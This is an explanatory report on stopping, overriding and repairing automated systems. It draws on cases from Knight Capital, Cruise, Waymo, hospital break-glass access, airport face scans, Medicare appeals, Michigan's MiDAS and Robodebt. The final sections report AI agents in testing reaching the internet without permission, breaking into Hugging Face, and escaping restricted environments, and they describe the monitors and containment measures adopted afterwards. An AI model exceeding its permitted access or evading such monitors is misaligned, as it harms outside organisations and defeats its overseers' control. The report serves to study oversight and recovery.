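A kill function works only after a person decides to use it, so an automatic limit usually protects better against a fast failure. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the shares were piling up, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. A connected limit would have stopped the trading almost at once, and even a $200 million limit would have stopped it in under 90 seconds.

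However, a limit detects only unusual amounts. If the benefits system wrongly refuses 20 people a day, it may never exceed a limit on refusals, so someone still has to notice the errors and press the button. If a limit is so tight that it stops normal work every week, staff will raise it or switch it off.

### The Cruise crash of 2023

A stopping manoeuvre can itself injure someone. On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

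The car was pulling over because its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, according to an outside review that Cruise commissioned. Pulling over is often sensible, since a car stopped in a lane can cause another crash. But it is safe only if nobody is under the car, and the software did not register that the woman was there.

A failure can damage the information a system needs to reach its safe state. After any contact with a person, a car should stay where it is until a human has checked around and beneath it, even if this blocks the road for a while. Regulators accused Cruise of pausing the video of its crash before the part that showed the car dragging a pedestrian. The company lost its driverless permits and never regained them.

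The California Department of Motor Vehicles' regulations, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, call a driverless car's safe state a "minimal risk condition". They define it as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Because the definition concerns only crashes, a car that stops across the exit of a fire station could satisfy it.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

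On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but so many asked for confirmation at once that staff fell behind. Cars waited for answers on already congested streets.

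The California State Assembly counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure probably also counts stops, because Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's fleet in the city at about 1,000.

SFCTA reports that at least three of the cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved and were once on hold for 53 minutes.

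A single car at a quiet junction can safely stop and ask for help. This fails when hundreds of cars do it together, because they all need the same remote staff and the same roads. Some robotaxis blocked each other. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that a company may have to free certain cars before others can move, which is difficult if it treats each car as independent.

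Waymo eventually paused the service, directed the whole fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to its depots in waves. Doing this earlier would probably have kept more cars out of the way. A company could decide in advance when to stop its fleet, for example when more than 50 cars have waited over two minutes for an answer.

Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. This should reduce requests, though it also removes a human check at some of them. The change won't help a car that needs advice but cannot reach anyone. Axios reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, while Waymo blames only the backlog.

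On 4 July 2026 more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks and blocked it for hours, according to KQED (2026), a San Francisco broadcaster. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) reports that Waymo cars caught in heavy traffic that day ran out of power and had to wait for tow trucks. A remote command can't move a car with an empty battery, so a robotaxi company also needs people with vehicles nearby.

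### What California requires for police and firefighters

A firefighter who finds a driverless car in front of a hydrant is neither its overseer nor its passenger, but needs it to move at once. Since 1 July 2026, under a statute published by the legal website FindLaw, companies that run driverless cars in California must:

- answer a dedicated emergency phone line within 30 seconds, through someone who knows the situation of all the company's cars on the road;
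- equip each car with a voice link that lets responders beside it reach a remote operator within 30 seconds;
- make sure that the operator can immobilise the car, move it as the responder directs or let the responder move it;
- give police and firefighters access to the car's manual override, if it has one, and train them to use it;
- direct the fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving an emergency message.

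Fast answers would have helped in December, but the law sets no deadline for the car itself to move. The two-minute limit applies only to sending the instruction, so an officer cannot assume that the street will be clear by then. A stalled goods lorry can block far more of a street than a taxi, but lorries of at least 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) are exempt from the requirements for a voice link and override access. The motor vehicle department may set its own rules for them.

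Companies must now also report when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a person to drive or retrieve it. The report must state how long the car was stuck there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. According to the California State Assembly, the department previously learned of such cases only from social media and the news.

From July 2028, SB 1246, the law that sets rules for remote drivers, will also add local penalties for cars that block responders for more than 30 minutes. The penalties can reach $10,000, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Companies will have to tell local authorities where their cars are during a system-wide failure and provide "local incident technicians" who can help at the scene. The technicians may matter more than the fines, because a ten-minute delay can kill someone in an ambulance but would not trigger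 a penalty.

San Francisco officials and Waymo agree that responders do too much of the work of removing stalled cars, according to SFCTA. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency department, told a hearing in March 2026 that responders were becoming "default roadside assistance", as quoted in Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Waymo said responders had asked for the ability to move its cars, and that it wanted to limit its use. Responders need the override for the minutes when nobody else is there, but if they use it routinely, the company saves money on staff while the city pays for the work.

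Outsiders can also misuse a stop mechanism. In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. An override therefore has to be quick enough to use in an emergency but hard to abuse. Hospitals have dealt with the same conflict in their computer systems for decades.

### Break-glass access in hospitals

Hospitals usually restrict a patient's electronic record to the staff who are treating her. If she arrives unconscious and the doctor on duty is not one of them, she could die because the doctor cannot see her record. Many systems therefore have a "break-glass" function, named after the pane that people smash to reach a fire alarm. The doctor gives a reason and gets access immediately. The system logs the override, and someone reviews it later. In the United States, health privacy rules require hospitals to have a procedure for reaching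 electronic records in an emergency.

Break-glass access lets staff open a file in an emergency without prior approval, and someone reviews the access afterwards. This is sensible when a delay could do more harm than a wrongful look at a file. It depends on the review, because employees who are curious about a neighbour's record are deterred only if they expect someone to ask why they opened it.

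Staff may override the lock so often that nobody can review the overrides properly. Røstad and Edsberg studied access logs from Norwegian hospitals in 2006 and found that overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. In one month, staff used overrides to open the records of more than half the patients whose files they accessed. Many of the logged reasons were standard phrases that explained little, and the log was too large to check for misuse. The study covered one region's system twenty years ago, so it doesn't show how often hospital staff override locks today.

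The numbers were probably high because the normal permissions did not fit the way staff worked, for instance when patients moved between wards. They are not evidence that staff were snooping. A hospital with 10,000 overrides a month would need about 830 hours to review them all at five minutes each. If 95% come from routine transfers, changing the permissions so that those transfers no longer need an override would leave 500, which would take about 42 hours to review.

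The benefits office could use the same arrangement. If the system has suspended a claimant's payment and she will lose her room that evening, a caseworker could release one week's money at once, give a one-line reason and have a colleague check the decision the next day. The form should stay short so that it doesn't discourage caseworkers from stepping in. The office should also count how often caseworkers do this. If they release money every day, the rule that suspends payments is probably wrong.

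### Stopping a software agent

Closing an AI agent's window may only turn off the display while the agent keeps running. Suppose a benefits office uses an agent to process claims, and the agent has started several copies of itself to fetch tax records, scheduled a job for midnight and sent 60 letters to the printer. To stop it completely, the office has to revoke its access, shut down the copies, cancel the scheduled work and deal with whatever the agent has already sent.

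The office should normally cut off the agent's access first, meaning the passwords, keys and digital passes that let it use other systems. This also limits any copy of the agent that nobody knows about. Some passes stay valid until they expire, even after an administrator closes the account. With one-hour passes, a forgotten copy could keep working for up to an hour, and ten-minute passes would reduce this to ten minutes. Cutting off access during a payment run can leave it half finished, so the office still needs the unique payment references.

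Staff then have to shut down every running copy, including any helpers the agent started. They can do this reliably only if the office keeps a list of these copies and helpers outside the agent's control. The stop should act on the computers and accounts the agent needs, because an instruction to stop works only if the agent follows it. The agent should have no permission to change the stop. The agent incidents of 2026, covered in the section on repairing damage, make this a practical concern.

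Staff who stop an AI agent should also cancel its scheduled jobs and any messages waiting in a queue, and check that no other program is set to restart it automatically. Scheduled jobs are easy to forget because nothing appears to be running, but they may start hours later, when no staff are present, and under a different account.

Stopping the agent cannot recall an email or a bank transfer that another organisation has already processed. The office therefore needs a log of what the agent sent, to whom and when, so that staff can contact the recipients. The office can also delay actions so that staff have time to cancel them. If the printer holds all refusal letters until five o'clock, a reviewer who discovers the fault at three can still pull the 60 letters.

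## Giving people a way to opt out and reach a human

A reviewer at a benefits office can stop a wrong refusal letter before it goes out, but the claimant has to rely on opting out of the automated system or appealing to a human. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022, describes both routes in detail. It was never binding and is now available only on an archived website, but designers can still use it as a checklist.

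### What the Blueprint expected

The White House wanted organisations to tell people briefly and clearly that they may opt out, and how. A person should then handle their case without imposing unreasonable delay or effort on them, and they should not be worse off for opting out. People should also be able to reach a person who can put things right if the system fails or makes an error, or if they want to contest the result.

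If that person overrules the system, the organisation should record the new decision in every part of the system, undo the effects of the old one and guard against repeating the error. These steps are easy to neglect. For example, a caseworker might reverse a refusal after the housing department has received its overnight copy of the refusal. Unless someone corrects that copy too, the claimant will lose her rent subsidy even though her appeal succeeded.

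Reaching a person does not help if that person won't act. The White House describes a patient who could not get pain medication because a hospital's software had confused her medication history with her dog's. Even after she found the cause, the doctors were afraid to override the system.

The opt-out applies only "where appropriate", which depends partly on what people can reasonably expect in the situation. A company that doesn't want to offer an opt-out could easily convince itself that its customers don't expect one. The White House also asked for regular public reports on how many people request a human, their average and longest waits, and how often they have to ask again. These figures would make it harder for companies to offer an opt-out in name only.

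### Designing a usable opt-out

The benefits office should state on the claim form that the system will decide the claim unless the claimant asks for a caseworker, and how long each route currently takes. To test this notice, the office could ask 20 claimants, just after they fill in the form, who will decide their claim, and rewrite the notice if several don't know.

Opting out should take one step and require no reason. The simplest design is to make everyone answer the question "Who should decide your claim?", with neither option selected in advance. The office should also let people opt out by phone, on paper and at the counter, because those who struggle with an automated system may need a person most. Colorado once required people applying for unemployment benefits to verify their identity with a smartphone. No human alternative was readily available, and according to the White House,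 many people could not get benefits as a result.

A caseworker who decides a claim in place of the system needs the whole file and the authority to award the claim, but she should not see the system's recommendation. Otherwise, automation bias might lead her to follow it rather than judge the claim herself. If the claimant appeals, a different caseworker should review the decision.

Manual decisions should take about as long as automated ones. If they can't, the office could pay a provisional amount while claimants wait. It should also not count opting out toward any fraud score, since claimants who think opting out looks suspicious will be afraid to do it.

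Some claimants will opt out only after the system has begun processing their data. The caseworker still needs their payslips, but not the score the system calculated from them. The office should therefore delete the score, recall any copies it has sent elsewhere and stop using the file to train the system.

People can easily mistake a partial opt-out for a full one. In a US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) trial of face recognition, passengers who had signed up could refuse to have their photo taken at any point. But TSA said the gallery that the system searched might still contain a template made from a photo the passenger had given the government earlier.

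Emergencies need a separate route to a human. The White House expected a person to be available immediately where a delay would do harm. Claimants therefore need a phone line, open in the evening as well, to the caseworkers who can release a week's money at once. The office should reserve this line for people about to lose housing, food or medicine, because otherwise everyone in the ordinary queue will have a reason to call it.

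### Refusing beforehand or appealing afterwards

An opt-out protects people who foresee a problem. A self-employed claimant who knows that her irregular income doesn't fit official forms can ask for a caseworker from the start. But an opt-out does nothing for a claimant whose former employer reported the wrong leaving date, because she has no reason to expect trouble. It also doesn't help people who don't know that a system will decide their claim, or people who are too short of money to risk a slower decision.

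The claimant with the wrong leaving date can appeal once the refusal arrives, if the letter shows which income figure the office used. She also needs the time, health, language skills and paperwork to pursue an appeal. Appeals don't help people who lack these or who assume the office must be right. They also come too late for someone who has already lost her home.

Neither route helps a claimant who receives €30 a month too little and never notices. The office can find such errors only by checking claims itself.

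Some people object to the processing itself, even when the result is correct. A traveller who doesn't want an agency to scan her face needs a way to opt out, because an appeal after the scan doesn't help her. A benefits office can usually correct a wrong result later, so claimants need at least a way to appeal, and an opt-out is most valuable to those with unusual circumstances.

### Face scans at US airports

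TSA's checkpoint cameras compare a passenger's face with the photo on her ID. Passengers may decline and have an officer check the ID instead. The agency tells them that this won't take longer and that they won't lose their place in line, as Travel Noire's *For Or Against Biometric Processing At Airports?* reports.

Many passengers never learn that they have this choice. *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) analysed 420 survey responses about trips through 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. Of the respondents, 55.5% saw no sign about opting out, and 99% said that no officer had told them about it. Nearly half of the 187 who did see a sign said they had received no clear information about the programme.

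Of the 174 respondents who did not ask to opt out, 83 didn't know they could. Another 48 said the scan had happened before they had a chance to refuse, and 35 felt uncomfortable asking or feared the consequences. The other eight answered only that they had not asked. An agency that assumed everyone who stayed silent was willing would therefore be wrong about most of this group.

Of the 237 people who asked to opt out, 195 succeeded, 29 failed and 13 couldn't tell. Their treatment varied widely. One officer in Las Vegas replied, "That's fine, you just have to tell me." Others told travellers that the scan was mandatory or that refusing would put them on a list. Of the 192 people who described how officers had treated them, 130 reported negative treatment. Another 27 respondents described extra manual screening after they opted out, and in one case the delay contributed to a missed flight.

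These figures come from the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group that wants TSA to stop using face recognition. It recruited respondents through its website, social media and newsletters while telling people about their right to refuse. Its respondents probably knew more about that right than most passengers do, so the share of all passengers who don't know about it may be even higher than in the survey. But people with a bad experience had more reason to respond, so the survey probably overstates how often officers are rude.

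Most passengers might accept the scan even if they understood the choice. In a 2026 survey by the airline trade association IATA, 87% of passengers who had used biometrics at an airport were satisfied, according to Travel Noire. IATA promotes the technology, so its survey isn't neutral either. Neither survey measures how many passengers refuse the scan. TSA could find out by counting how often officers check an ID by hand because the passenger declined the scan.

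Better signs are a partial remedy. In 2020 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that Customs and Border Protection signs gave limited information on how to opt out and were not always on display. GAO recommended improving the notices and has since marked that recommendation as implemented. Engadget's *You don't have to let TSA scan your face* reports that signs at TSA checkpoints can still be in small print, in places where travellers are unlikely to look, or missing altogether. The wording can also obscure the choice. The Regulatory Review's *TSA Facial Recognition Raises Traveler Rights Concerns* summarises an objection by a scholar named Redmon that signs often refer to "biometric identity technology" instead of face recognition.

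Officers could solve most of this by asking each passenger, "Photo or manual check?" The question takes about two seconds, and people too hurried to read a sign would still hear it. It also spares them having to challenge someone in uniform.

### Why a high overturn rate is not an error rate

The best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that cover 33 million Americans in the public Medicare programme. These plans require advance approval for some care, such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. Some insurers use AI to review the requests, but the figures cover all denials, whether or not AI was involved, so they are evidence about appeals in general rather than about AI.

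Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million at least in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the denials, but 80.7% of the appeals succeeded fully or partly.

It is tempting to conclude that four in five denials were wrong. But people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so appeals are not a random sample. The 2024 figures leave a huge range of possible error rates. There were about 470,000 appeals, of which about 380,000 succeeded, or 9% of all denials. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million denials. If all of those were right, about 9% of denials were wrong, and if all of them were wrong, about 98% were. (This treats every successful appeal as proof of an error, though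 KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a required document.)

A random sample of denials gives a much better estimate of how many are wrong than the success rate of appeals does. The inspector general of the US health department had experts examine 250 denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* estimates that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. More than 80% of appeals succeeded in 2019, but that figure covers only the denials that people appealed.

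In 2019, patients or doctors appealed 7.5% of denials, so successful appeals amounted to about 6% of all denials. Even if every successful appeal corrected a real error, appeals corrected fewer than half of the wrong denials. This comparison is rough, because the inspector general examined only one week and only the larger insurers, but it fits the idea that many people with a good case never appeal.

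The share of denials that people appealed in 2024 also varied by insurer, from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. Insurers may differ both in how often they wrongly deny claims and in how easy they make it to appeal. A manager at the benefits office who sees few appeals therefore can't tell whether claimants are satisfied or have given up.

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires online platforms, except small ones, to offer appeals. Users have at least six months to complain free of charge when a platform removes their post or suspends their account. Platforms may not decide complaints solely by automated means, but the act requires only that qualified staff supervise the decisions. Platforms must also publish how many complaints they receive, the median time they take to decide them and how many decisions they reverse. As in Medicare, the reversal rate is limited because it covers only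 decisions that people complained about. Someone whose post about a demonstration is removed may not bother to complain once the demonstration is over.

The act also lets people complain when a platform leaves up illegal content they reported. Platforms can therefore hear about both kinds of error, whereas the benefits office rarely hears about overpayments.

### Staffing the human alternative

If 5% of the benefits office's 10,000 monthly claimants opt out and each manual decision takes 40 minutes, the decisions will take 333 hours a month. At 130 hours per person, this is about 2.6 caseworkers, so the office needs three. The 300 hours a month saved by automating renewals would cover most of the work, provided the office has not already cut the jobs of the staff who handled them.

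If it hires only one caseworker, she can decide 195 of the 500 claims each month, and the queue grows by 305.

| Time since the start | Claims waiting | Wait for someone who opts out now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 305 | 1.6 months |
| 3 months | 915 | 4.7 months |
| 6 months | 1,830 | 9.4 months |
| 12 months | 3,660 | 18.8 months |

Claimants still have a formal right to opt out, but those with rent due next week can't wait long enough to use it. Once people hear about the wait, fewer will opt out. If the number falls to 195 a month, the queue stops growing, and the manager may conclude that one caseworker was enough. The office should look at the opt-out rate together with the waiting time, and ask some of the claimants who chose the system whether the wait influenced them.

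Even three caseworkers have little spare capacity. If one is away for a month, the other two decide 390 claims and leave 110 waiting. After she returns, the team needs more than five weeks to clear them.

A clearer notice could also lead more people to opt out. If 15% of people opted out, the manual decisions would take 1,000 hours a month, the work of nearly eight caseworkers. An office with a fixed budget therefore has a reason to keep its notice vague. The office would do better to introduce the opt-out in one district first, with the clearest notice it can write, and use the opt-out rate there to decide how many caseworkers to hire for the whole office.

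Appeals need fewer staff. If the office refuses 2,000 claims a month and claimants appeal as often as Medicare Advantage patients did in 2024, it will receive 230 appeals a month. At 40 minutes each, these will take 153 hours, which is the work of about 1.2 caseworkers. But the staffing need is lower partly because some people who should have appealed didn't.

### Objections to opting out

A claimant who opts out may get a worse decision. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled showed that people often do worse than a good system, and people also make mistakes when they process claims manually. HHS OIG estimated that 18% of the payment requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied had met the rules. Most of the wrong denials in its sample came from human error, such as overlooking a document, or from errors in the insurers' processing systems.

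If the benefits office's caseworkers get 5% of claims wrong and the system gets 2% wrong, the 500 opt-outs will lead to 25 wrong decisions instead of 10. But the claimants who opt out may not be typical. If many of them have irregular incomes and the system would get 10% of the 500 claims wrong, the caseworkers will reduce errors from 50 to 25. The office can estimate which case is closer to the truth by testing the system and its caseworkers on old claims from people in circumstances similar to those of the claimants who opt out.

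The office should then publish both error rates on the claim form. Some claimants will still prefer a caseworker because they can explain themselves to her, which seems reasonable even if the risk of error is somewhat higher. If the manual decisions are very poor, the office should improve them anyway, because it will need the same staff whenever the system fails.

Caseworkers can also be more biased than the system. The Joint Research Centre's experiment with the fair AI showed this for gender. The White House expected organisations to check that their human fallback treats people as equitably as the automated system does. The benefits office could compare the results of similar claims by gender and nationality, and have a second caseworker decide a sample of claims without seeing the first decision.

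People might also abuse the opt-out. Someone with undeclared income might ask for a caseworker, hoping the caseworker won't check the tax records. The office can prevent this by applying the same rules and requiring the same documents on the automated and manual routes. Assigning caseworkers at random stops claimants from choosing a lenient one, and a claimant who loses on one route should have to appeal instead of starting again on the other. These rules won't prevent all abuse, but the office can check a random sample of manual awards to see whether it is common enough to matter.

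The most serious objection is that some systems cannot work if people can opt out. People committing fraud, for example, would be the first to opt out of fraud detection. The objection is valid there, but deployers can apply it too broadly. According to Biometric Update's *Airlines push back against Senate effort to limit TSA facial recognition*, the airline industry estimates that eliminating or severely restricting face scans would force TSA to shift nearly 75% of its budget to staffing. That estimate comes from an interested party, and it concerns a much bigger change than an opt-out. If a few passengers decline, officers can check their IDs by hand, and the cameras still work for everyone else.

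An agency can refuse to let people opt out of fraud screening but still require a person to decide before anyone loses money. The White House describes an unemployment insurance system that wrongly flagged people as fraudsters because of small discrepancies or complexities in their files. They lost wages and tax refunds without a chance to explain themselves or have a person review their case. Letting claimants opt out would have defeated the purpose of the screening, but a caseworker could have phoned them before the state took the money.

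A few frauds happen too fast for this. If the office has good reason to think a payment is about to go to someone using a stolen identity, it could hold the money for two days while a caseworker contacts the claimant. If the caseworker hasn't decided by then, the office should release at least enough for rent and food, so that the delay doesn't leave an honest claimant unable to cover them.

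## Repairing the damage and deciding when to restart

Holding a doubtful payment for two days can prevent a loss, but an office often discovers a failure only after the letters and the money have gone out. It then has to take seven steps:

1. Contain the failure, so that the system makes no more wrong decisions.
2. Work out which decisions or actions the failure affected.
3. Tell the people concerned.
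4. Undo the wrong decisions, and compensate people for losses that a reversal can't undo.
5. Do the work another way in the meantime.
6. Find the cause.
7. Restart only on conditions that someone has written down.

The steps overlap. A claimant whose rent is due can't wait until the office finds the cause, so the office needs another way to decide claims from the first day. But it should not restart the AI system until it has found the cause, because the same failure may happen again.

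### What missing logs cost

Suppose the benefits system's error rate rises from 2% to 10% and nobody notices for a month. The system gets 1,000 of that month's 10,000 decisions wrong, 800 more than it would have at the old rate. If the office has no logs showing which claims the fault affected, it has to reopen all 10,000, which takes 1,000 hours. Its three reviewers have 390 hours a month between them, so they would need more than two and a half months even if they did nothing else, while another 10,000 claims arrived each month.

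The main obstacle to reopening every claim is a lack of staff, not money. At €5 a claim, reopening them all would cost €50,000, while the extra errors do €800,000 of harm if each costs €1,000. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors and wrongly reverse 1% of correct decisions would still leave 490 wrong decisions after reading every file.

Good logs make the job much smaller. If an update caused the system to misread the payslips of people with two jobs, and the office has recorded the software version, documents and income figure behind each decision, it can pick out the 1,500 claimants with two jobs. Their claims contain 830 of the errors, including the 800 caused by the update and about 30 that the system would have made anyway. Reading these claims takes 150 hours. Once the provider has corrected the fault, the office can also run the claims through the system again and first read those whose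 result changes. It needs the original documents to do this, because a claimant's tax record may be different a month later.

Without logs, the office should begin with the refusals. It normally issues about 2,000 a month, which take 200 hours to read, and the people refused include those most likely to lose a home over the mistake.

The office should write to all 1,500 claimants with two jobs, even though 670 of them received correct decisions. If it writes only to those whose decisions its reviewers have confirmed were wrong, it will miss people whose cases contain errors the reviewers overlooked. The letter should state which income figure the system used, so that claimants can spot a wrong one. It should not ask them to appeal, since the office made the mistake and has the file.

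### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan failed at several of these steps. Its unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The system identified supposed fraud and assessed penalties. Government Technology reports that it ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, on cases dating back to 2007.

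During that time it flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The result led Congressman Sander Levin to call for a review of all the automated findings, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

The agency then turned to roughly 28,000 cases that the computer had identified but staff had played some part in. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

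Findings that involved staff were therefore wrong about half as often as the fully automated ones. The agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, so staff may have received clearer cases of fraud. Even so, nearly half of the people they helped accuse were innocent.

In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a person's quarterly wages. If a worker earned $6,000 in January and then lost her job, averaging that over the quarter's 13 weeks gives about $460 a week, which makes her truthful claim for February look like fraud. Staff who start from the same average will probably reach the same conclusion, so an office that takes work back from a faulty system has to check that its staff aren't using the same faulty method. Michigan would also have found more of its errors sooner if it had searched from the start for all cases that used averaged wages, whether or not a person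 had been involved.

In 2016 the state auditor found that the agency's 2014 notices were inadequate, which kept people from appealing in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

Repayment took the longest. According to the Ford School, about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and the settlement was $20 million. Those affected waited nearly nine years for it. Some kept losing money after the agency had accepted that they were innocent. In Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021), one woman said the state had cleared her of fraud but was still taking nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks towards a debt of almost $2,600. If she was right, the agency had reversed the finding without cancelling the resulting debt.

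Michigan eventually contained the failure by ending automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. Trained staff now make these decisions. According to Bridge Michigan, the agency later awarded a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, which is almost four times the amount of the settlement.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake by spreading the annual income in people's tax records evenly over the year. The Australian tax year starts in July. Someone who claimed benefits from July to December and then earned A$13,000 between January and June would appear to have earned A$500 a fortnight even while on benefits, so her truthful income reports would look false. The government pursued hundreds of thousands of people for false debts until a court ruled the scheme illegal, according to TRT World (2025).

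Here the failed step was containment, because officials had been warned. According to The Daily Aus' *Govt makes $475 million settlement for Robodebt victims*, a royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, found that some senior public servants knew the scheme was probably unlawful and covered up suggestions that it was. Better reviewers could not have solved this, because the rule itself was wrong and the people with the power to stop it had reasons to keep it. A warning about a whole scheme therefore needs to reach someone who did not design it and doesn't depend on its savings, such as an auditor or an ombudsman.

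In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the commission's verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission also linked the scheme to at least three suicides, which compensation cannot undo.

The government settled a first class action in November 2020. It agreed to repay A$751 million in unlawfully collected debts and add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. The royal commission reported in 2023, and what it revealed about officials led to an appeal against the settlement. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal* reports that about 450,000 people had signed on to the class action, so they would receive an average of roughly A$1,050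 each if all of them qualify. TRT World reports that repayments and compensation now total A$2.4 billion.

Australia had agreed on compensation before it knew the full cause. It was right not to make people wait until 2023 for their own money. An office in this position should at once repay what it plainly owes, and leave people free to claim more if an inquiry later shows that its conduct was worse than it seemed.

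### The attack on Hugging Face

When an AI agent causes damage, the organisation that suffers it may not know whose system was responsible, a problem that neither Michigan nor Australia had. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates below, and the blogger Philipp Dubach gives the date Hugging Face cut off access.

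| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw agents using the internet without permission. |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after agents had overloaded an internal service. |
| By 8 July | OpenAI had rebuilt the service and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. |
| 11 July | Agents entered Hugging Face's systems. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off their access. |
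| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack. |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI set off an investigation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement and had notified Hugging Face. |

OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and told the public without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But Hugging Face could only protect itself. The agents stayed active inside OpenAI's network until 19 July, and nobody outside OpenAI could have stopped them there.

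The earlier restart was probably the most damaging mistake. OpenAI repaired the service that had failed on 4 July before it understood what the agents had been doing with it. The leaders who handled that outage did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May. They restarted the evaluations, and within days the agents were attacking another company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

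OpenAI had monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning, but had not switched it on for these evaluations. The company says the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It bases this claim on its own test, which it ran after the break-in, when it knew what to look for.

Disclosure helped people well beyond Hugging Face. It prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July the company disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. OpenAI has also reviewed its agents' past activity. By late October, three months after the attack, it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company can notify people only once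 it knows which systems its agents accessed, so it depends on logs as much as the benefits office does.

### How OpenAI paused and restarted

After the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided which kinds of work could safely resume, according to its 18 August post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it intended to release.

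The post sets out these requirements for the work that resumed:

- Code that a model writes must run in a more strictly isolated environment.
- Riskier work must have tighter barriers between it and the internet.
- Automated monitors must watch all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of OpenAI's strongest.
- If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they should pause the activity.

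OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and restarted it once the new requirements were in place. It continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

These conditions mostly describe what OpenAI had to install. OpenAI also said it wanted more evidence that its models would behave as intended, but its posts don't specify any result that would have kept the large run stopped. Anyone can check whether a monitor is running, but that check gives little information about how much the monitor misses.

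Twenty-three days after that restart, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. This time a monitor detected it, as The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models again, for 11 days. The new monitoring had improved detection, but the other new barriers had not kept the model off the internet.

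OpenAI tested its defences harder before the second restart by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several ways out. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

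By November, OpenAI also required an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough, for every research task in which a model acts as an agent. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, and released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

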